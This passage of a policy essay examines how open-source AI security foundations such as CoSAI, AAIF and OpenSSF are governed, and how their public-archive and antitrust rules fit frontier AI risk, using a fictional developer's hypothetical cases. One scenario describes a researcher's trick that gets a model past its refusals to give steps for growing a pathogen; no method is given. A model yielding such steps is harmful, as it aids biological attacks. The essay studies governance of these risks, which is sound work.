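Moving a project to a foundation can reduce its founder's control. Yue and Nagle (2024), in *Igniting Innovation*, compared companies' contributions to PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, before and after Meta transferred it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta contributed less after the transfer, and outside companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from companies such as chipmakers, whose products need to work well with PyTorch. Companies that mainly used the toolkit did not increase their contributions in the same way.

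If the same thing happens at CoSAI as at PyTorch, Google and Cisco should do a smaller share of the work, and companies that sell AI security products should take over much of it. A bank that only wants to follow the Risk Map would have less reason to assign an engineer to it. PyTorch is one very popular software project, so the comparison is only suggestive. CoSAI could test the prediction by publishing, a year after each donation, what proportion of accepted changes came from outside the donor and who approved them.

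### Three defences of sponsor control

The day after AAIF launched, Melvin Carvalho called it "a pay for access model" on a public mailing list. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that such fees mostly pay for management and administrative staff, and pointed to the dues at the World Wide Web Consortium and the Eclipse Foundation.

Cornejo is right that somebody has to pay the staff. Under OpenSSF's charter, the Linux Foundation keeps 9 per cent of the first $1 million OpenSSF receives each year, and 6 per cent of anything above that, for membership records, finance and personnel. Dues from 13 Premier members come to $3.25 million, of which the Linux Foundation would keep $225,000. OpenSSF has the remainder for its own staff and projects, and companies that provide so much money can reasonably expect a say in how it is spent.

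Funders can have a say without holding most of the votes. CoSAI's premier sponsors pay more than twice the highest general rate for the same single vote, and AAIF's Gold members each pay $200,000 for a share in one seat. Both examples suggest that companies will pay for access, publicity and useful work even without control. A foundation that gave contributors a third of its board seats might lose a few sponsors, but probably not most of them.

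Defenders also point out that technical work is open to people who pay nothing. Anyone can contribute writing and code to all three coalitions, and CoSAI's workstream leads don't have to come from sponsors. Decisions are less open. Contributors elect most of OpenSSF's technical council, but AAIF's eight Platinum companies fill its entire Technical Committee, which recommends projects for admission. An independent developer can therefore improve MCP without paying but has no vote on whether AAIF should admit a competing project.

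As a last resort, open licences allow anyone unhappy with the sponsors to copy the work and leave. Developers did this successfully after the company behind the database Redis adopted more restrictive licences in March 2024. Within days, they started Valkey from the last open version, with support from engineers at Amazon, Google and Oracle and with the Linux Foundation as host. A few volunteers with the same legal rights would have struggled to maintain a database that thousands of businesses depended on.

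Leaving is harder for standards than for software, because a standard is useful only if others follow it too. Those who left would also have to give up the name. If they changed a CoSAI specification, board members' patent promises might not cover products that followed the new version. Nobody can copy Akrites' most valuable asset, early access to confidential reports. The right to leave therefore restrains sponsors most in a large software project with several wealthy users, and least in the closed groups where outsiders can least easily check members' decisions.

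### Who is missing from the boards

Most people on these boards work for companies that make or sell software. Some large software users also have seats. Morgan Stanley and Capital One are on OpenSSF's board, and Bloomberg is on AAIF's. Neither board lists a hospital, school, university or consumer group, although OpenSSF's includes one elected individual and a representative of the Rust Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Rust programming language.

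Associate members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) pay nothing and can take part in technical work, but they can't vote, even for the Gold representative. New Associates in May 2026 included Consumer Reports, the University of Washington and the US Army, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Consumer Reports could propose a working group on agents that shop for people, for example, but the companies selling those agents would decide whether to fund the group's recommendations.

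A small software company must pay at least $200,000, the Gold price, for a share in a board vote at AAIF. At OpenSSF, it can pay $5,000 and vote for the General representatives. Two recent winners of OpenSSF elections come from the start-ups Kusari and Carabiner Systems. Unpaid maintainers have a weaker position, with one elected seat on OpenSSF's board and none set aside for them at AAIF.

CoSAI's $1,300 rate covers academic bodies, nonprofit trade associations, local governments and national agencies from developing economies. The wording does not clearly include charities that represent patients or consumers, so one with 40 employees might have to pay $6,300. A university can afford the fee but would have to sign the entity contributor licence agreement before taking its seat, and its lawyers may object to making patent commitments that cover work the university didn't write.

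Academics have done better on the board of OASIS Open, CoSAI's host. Its *Board of Directors* page lists people from the University of Oslo and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory alongside employees of Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA. OASIS's members elect the directors, so researchers can win seats without paying for them.

These absences matter little when engineers are choosing a format for digital signatures, but they matter more when a coalition decides how much risk an AI agent may pose to a customer, or whether the customer or the vendor should bear the cost of a failure. CoSAI published a framework for dividing that responsibility in May 2026, when two industry coalitions and OWASP held its outside seats. CoSAI now has four workstreams, so its rules allow a fourth outside seat. The governing board could give that seat to a patients' or consumers' organisation without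 changing the rules or charging the organisation a fee.

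## How the inherited rules handle frontier AI risk

CoSAI's board could give a patients' organisation a seat with one decision. Frontier AI risk is harder to accommodate, because some of the information is too dangerous to publish and competitors are not allowed to make some of the decisions together.

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Corvane, brings four pieces of work to a host foundation:

- a guide to protecting AI agents from prompt injection, with some code
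- an unpatched flaw in a free software library that Corvane and its rivals all use
- a test result showing that Corvane's unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, together with the model's planned launch date of 1 March
- a promise, which three rivals would also make, to hold back new models until they pass an agreed safety test

The flaw would go to Akrites. CoSAI is the natural place for the guide. The test result and the promise would also go to CoSAI, but only because no other coalition fits them better.

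| Question | Guide | Unpatched flaw | Test result and launch date | Joint promise to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes | Probably not for a standard, though CoSAI could publish a paper | No |
| Who could attend? | Any contributor | The response team; Akrites has not published wider access rules | Any contributor, where practical | Any contributor, where practical |
| Where would the record be? | A public archive | A confidential platform | A public archive, permanently | A public archive, permanently |
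| Which licence applies? | CC-BY 4.0 for text, Apache 2.0 for code | The library's own licence, for the fix | CC-BY 4.0 for a written report | CC-BY 4.0 for the text, which obliges nobody to keep the promise |
| What does the antitrust policy allow? | Open discussion | Discussion of the repair, with care over who hears early | No discussion of the date; the capability itself is risky | No discussion of release plans; the pact may be illegal per se |
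| Who could enforce the result? | Nobody | Maintainers can publish a fix but can't make users install it | Nobody; Corvane decides | Nobody, under the host's rules |

Foundations can easily publish the guide, since they exist to publish such material. The flaw can be handled in a separate confidential project that the Linux Foundation set up. The test result and the promise conflict with rules that work well for ordinary projects.

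### Public archives and the ban on deletion

A safety researcher at Corvane has found a trick that gets past her company's model's refusals and leads it to give some correct steps for growing a pathogen. She wants three rivals to check their own models for the same problem. A useful warning would include her questions, the trick and the correct steps, but those details would also help someone trying to grow the pathogen.

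OASIS's Open Project rules would require her to hold the technical discussion on approved tools that the public can see. A committee call wouldn't reliably be private either, since those meetings are normally open to contributors. She could telephone her counterparts privately, because OASIS's rules cover only project business. But then CoSAI would be contributing nothing, and each company's lawyers would have to assess the call without a host's procedures to rely on.

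If she posted the details in a repository by mistake, the ban on deletion would keep them there. Closing the project wouldn't help, because its repositories would stay public. A court order could get the details removed, but a request from a biosecurity expert might not. Under the open licence, anyone who had already copied the text could lawfully keep sharing it.

The ban on deletion stops a sponsor from erasing an embarrassing objection or withdrawing work that others rely on. OASIS's directors could keep that benefit and still add a narrow exception for hazardous material. An OASIS employee could hide the material, post a public notice that something had been hidden, and ask an expert who doesn't work for a sponsor to review the decision. A company might try to use the exception to hide criticism of its product, but people could at least see from the notice where to look.

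### Why the launch date is off limits

If Corvane's model comes out on 1 March, public health agencies and rivals with similar models need to know how long they have to prepare. But the Linux Foundation's ban on discussing product plans covers launch dates and product characteristics, so even sharing the finding about pathogens might break it. OASIS's catch-all rule probably has the same effect.

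The bar protects customers, because a rival that learns Corvane's launch has been delayed until June can postpone its own model or keep its prices high for another three months. A company that tells rivals "our model failed a safety test and will be late" is therefore giving them both a safety warning and commercially useful information.

Corvane could tell the others which kind of test to run and what result should worry them, without naming the model or the date. The Linux Foundation's lawyers may have some room to approve such an exchange, because the policy describes itself as conservative and isn't meant to create duties beyond those in antitrust law. They would first want a written plan that limits who receives the information and what recipients can do with it.

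### A safety test that nobody has to pass

A foundation could publish the safety test in Corvane's proposed pact, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model before the result came in, or after the model failed. Every standard under the Linux Foundation's policy is voluntary. The policy also provides that no foundation document limits a member's freedom to make, sell or use a product, so a charter clause obliging members to hold back a failed model would contradict it.

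The ban on obstructing products that don't conform would also prevent Corvane and its rivals from jointly pressing cloud companies to refuse untested models, even if they all thought such models were dangerous.

A voluntary test can still do some good. Corvane could announce that it will not launch until its model passes, and a bank could commit in its contracts to buying only models that have passed. But each company makes these decisions separately, and they help least with the developer that everyone else worries about, which may have no such customers and may not want to make such an announcement.

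### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

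Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies coordinated to calm fears about encryption after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

The statement does not mention any role for a host foundation, and neither obvious candidate would have been suitable. CoSAI's discussions have to be public. Akrites can work confidentially, and both companies helped found it, but it exists to repair open-source software. A maintainer can patch a flawed library, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that relies on it, and the method itself has to be replaced.

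Foundations are much better suited to that replacement. The companies and the government want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. Foundations can openly publish the guides, tested code and shared advice that other organisations will need. The Linux Foundation has hosted a Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance since 2024.

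Anthropic had treated a similar discovery differently that summer. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing them warned designers before anyone depended on HAWK, whereas publishing the later findings would have exposed people who already relied on the broken methods.

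This seems a sensible limit, but outsiders have to trust the companies when they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, because nobody can check that without seeing the methods.

### Does openness help defenders most?

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that open source became important because people could see how it worked, and that the same principle should apply to AI. It also argues that when organisations test systems together and share the evidence, one member's discovery can protect them all.

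Cryptographers have long followed a similar principle, trusting a method only after many people have publicly tried to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the developer and writer Willison (2026), welcomed AI's new skill in July because the world was choosing its next generation of encryption. He thought there could hardly be a better time to find weak methods, unless AI undermined all of them. The joint statement of December also cited Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

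Akrites makes the opposite case for unpatched flaws, calling such a flaw in widely used software "in effect, a weapon." Just Security's summer 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a fuller version of this case for AI models themselves. A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests and block attempts at misuse, but those safeguards don't constrain an open-weight model that people run themselves.

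The same article cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. The estimate partly supports both sides. Holding back a model gives defenders less time than it used to, but four months is long enough to patch many libraries if somebody organises the work.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps disappears when they discuss the same thing. The Linux Foundation hosts both Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance without obvious contradiction, because the alliance shares defensive tools and models while Akrites protects details of flaws that have no fix yet. Even the alliance's proposed incident exchange, SAFE, would collect reports in confidence.

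The main dispute is over model weights, because releasing them permanently gives attackers and defenders the same model. Whether to release them should depend on what defenders can do in response. Defenders can use a strong hacking model to find and repair their own flaws. They gain far less from a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, because vaccines and hospital capacity take years to build. The case for keeping Corvane's test result confidential is therefore stronger than it is for most software flaws, and it doesn't lapse when a patch comes out.

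### Closed subgroups and separate projects

The simplest remedy would be a private group inside an existing coalition. For CoSAI to host one, OASIS's directors would first have to change the formal rules, because Corvane couldn't safely rely on the handbook's offer of private discussions.

Meeting in private would also create legal risks. A body that excludes interested parties finds it harder to claim the protection that US law gives to open, balanced standards organisations. Privacy also doesn't make it lawful to discuss a forbidden subject. If four large competitors discuss unreleased models in private, with minutes that only they can read, they may look more suspicious than if they did so in an open meeting.

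The Frontier Model Forum admits only a few large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no start-ups. Even in this small group, according to Just Security, antitrust worries had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

A separate confidential project would be better than a private corner of CoSAI. The Linux Foundation could write a charter for findings about dangerous models, using Akrites as a pattern, and leave CoSAI's guides in the open. Its charter would need some terms that Akrites can manage without:

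- Independent staff would have to read the reports, as they would for SAFE.
- Each secret would need a review date, since there may never be a patch to end the embargo.
- The project would need a rule for warning developers that aren't members, who may be training equally dangerous models.

That last requirement has some support in the Linux Foundation's rule on sharing important reports with non-members, but the rule is a poor fit for hazardous information. A small developer needs to know that it should test whether its models help users with pathogens, but it doesn't need the prompts that produced such help. The project could therefore warn outsiders about the risk and withhold the prompts.

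A project like this would also be a tempting target for spies, because it would hold the most serious findings from several companies in one place. A company with excellent security might reasonably prefer to keep its findings to itself.

### A third party that pools reports

Rivals can warn each other without meeting. Corvane could send its full result to an independent body under a contract. The body would repeat the test, remove the company's name, the model's name and the launch date from the result, and tell other developers what to look for. Each developer would then decide alone whether to test, retrain or postpone. No competitor would learn another's plans, which would remove most of the antitrust problem.

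A precedent for this could already exist inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. Evaluators who worked at several developers could notice that two unreleased models had the same dangerous ability before either company knew about the other's model. Their contracts would have to let them pass on warnings but not commercial secrets.

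Even with pooling, other developers could often guess who had sent a report, as with SAFE. The body would also depend on fees or donations, probably from the companies it studied. A foundation could help with this dependence by holding the money and employing the staff, provided that sponsors had no say over individual findings.

The legal risk grows if the third party can order a pause as well as send a warning. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers an arrangement in which each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend than a direct pact among competitors, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A body that only sends warnings is legally safer but has no power over a developer that ignores them.

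### The government as recipient

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings, and Corvane could likewise report its test result. An agency can handle secrets under existing law and warn power companies or laboratories directly. Corvane could also tell the agency the launch date, since the agency doesn't sell a competing model.

Such reporting works less well when the government wants more time. According to Just Security, a recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release, and earlier reports had suggested 90 days. A company that offered 90 days on its own would fall two months behind rivals that offered 30. If several companies agreed to offer 90 days, they could be accused of restricting output.

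Telling only a government about a weakness also has drawbacks for everyone else. An intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes might prefer to keep the weakness for its own use, and the public would have no way of knowing. Hospitals and developers in other countries would depend on what the US government chose to pass on. In the cryptography case, the government did publicly call for a faster move to safer methods, which is some evidence that the arrangement can serve the public. But this is only one case, and it was an easy test because officials and companies wanted the same thing.

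### Antitrust scholarship on a joint pause

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the conflict between competition law and AI safety in a 2021 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They analyzed various kinds of cooperation among AI developers, mainly under European law, and looked for ways to design them to reduce the conflict. A joint pause was fairly unlikely at the time.

By 2026 scholars had a detailed scheme to analyse. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a form of coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes in five steps:

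1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and try to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, because a violation requires an agreement between companies. But a company that pauses alone mostly lets a competitor take the lead. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called on all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

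Felstead finds the worst difficulty with a formal pact, which would give each company more reason to trust the others. Commitments, duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that the companies agreed to limit supply. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without hearing the reasons for them. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety would be a doubtful defence because the Supreme Court ruled against the engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

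Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the rule against limits on output. The full case is slightly more encouraging than the quotation, because the Court considered the college sports association's reasons for restricting televised football. It did so because teams can't play a league sport without some joint rules, but it still struck the restrictions down. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can sell a model without its rivals' help.

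Companies might have a better argument based on the nature of the harm. An engineered pandemic would mostly hurt people who had never bought an AI subscription, and Felstead accepts that a court might view a monitored pause more favorably for that reason. But a company's chief lawyer must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general whom federal agencies don't control. Felstead argued in an earlier Lawfare article that the perception of enforcement risk alone can stop cautious companies from cooperating.

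### The proposed exemption

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would remove some of that risk. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays to address listed dangers. These dangers include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off.

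Corvane's pathogen result would fit the list. Its researcher could warn rivals directly, and the four companies could agree to delay their models if they told the Justice Department first. If someone sued, each company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address the danger. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the danger worse, even if the companies had meant well.

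The model is a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. The antitrust agencies had said in April 2014 that such sharing was generally acceptable, but companies still feared private lawsuits and state law, so Congress passed the statute 20 months later. The comparison is persuasive for sharing warnings but weaker for delaying products, because a delay deprives customers of something they want and sharing a hacker's address does not.

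The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose would be hard to apply to an agreed delay. A developer that is six weeks behind schedule gains when its rivals agree to wait six weeks, whatever its motives. The article comes from people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill, so the claim that the proposal would be hard to abuse deserves some caution.

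Others object to any exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for one a ruse. One expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the government should regulate developers in advance, since they had shown that their incentives did not favor safety. Several opponents of an exemption preferred official guidance, which agencies can correct more easily than Congress can amend a law. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the developers already face one private suit over an alleged slowdown.

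Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill.

Even with an antitrust exemption, the Linux Foundation would have to amend its list of barred subjects. Antitrust law overrides the foundation's policy where the two conflict, but a law that permits a conversation doesn't conflict with a policy that forbids it. The exemption also wouldn't change CoSAI's public archives and permanent records, which have nothing to do with antitrust.

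Protecting warnings is easier, and Congress could do it without settling the argument about delays. For delays, Felstead prefers a statute requiring every developer to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. This looks better than an exemption because the companies would be obeying the law and would have no need to conspire. The statute would also bind developers that had refused to join any pact.

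### The plans to slow development

The companies' own proposals have moved in the same direction over 2026. By June, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

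Amodei proposed a three-step plan that September. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was increasing the risks, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

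To address frontier AI risk, the White House relied heavily on companies policing themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and company board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

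Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This time he outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still does not consider a complete halt feasible or desirable. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards the principles, but the plan depends on a government that can compel other developers to follow them.

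Neither the three steps nor the five principles give a role to OASIS, the Linux Foundation or any other host. That is understandable, because controlling the pace of development requires someone who can stop an unwilling developer, and a foundation that sets voluntary standards can't do that.

A foundation could still supply part of what such a law would need. State and local governments have long written the private electrical code at issue in *Allied Tube* into law, making a voluntary text compulsory for builders. Congress could do the same with a test for dangerous capabilities. A foundation would publish the method and the pass mark after consulting outsiders, an independent tester would keep the questions secret, and a regulator would decide whether Corvane could launch on 1 March. Developers would have a strong incentive to pack the meetings that set the pass mark, as the steel producers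 did, so the foundation would need stricter limits on sponsors' votes than most of these coalitions have now.
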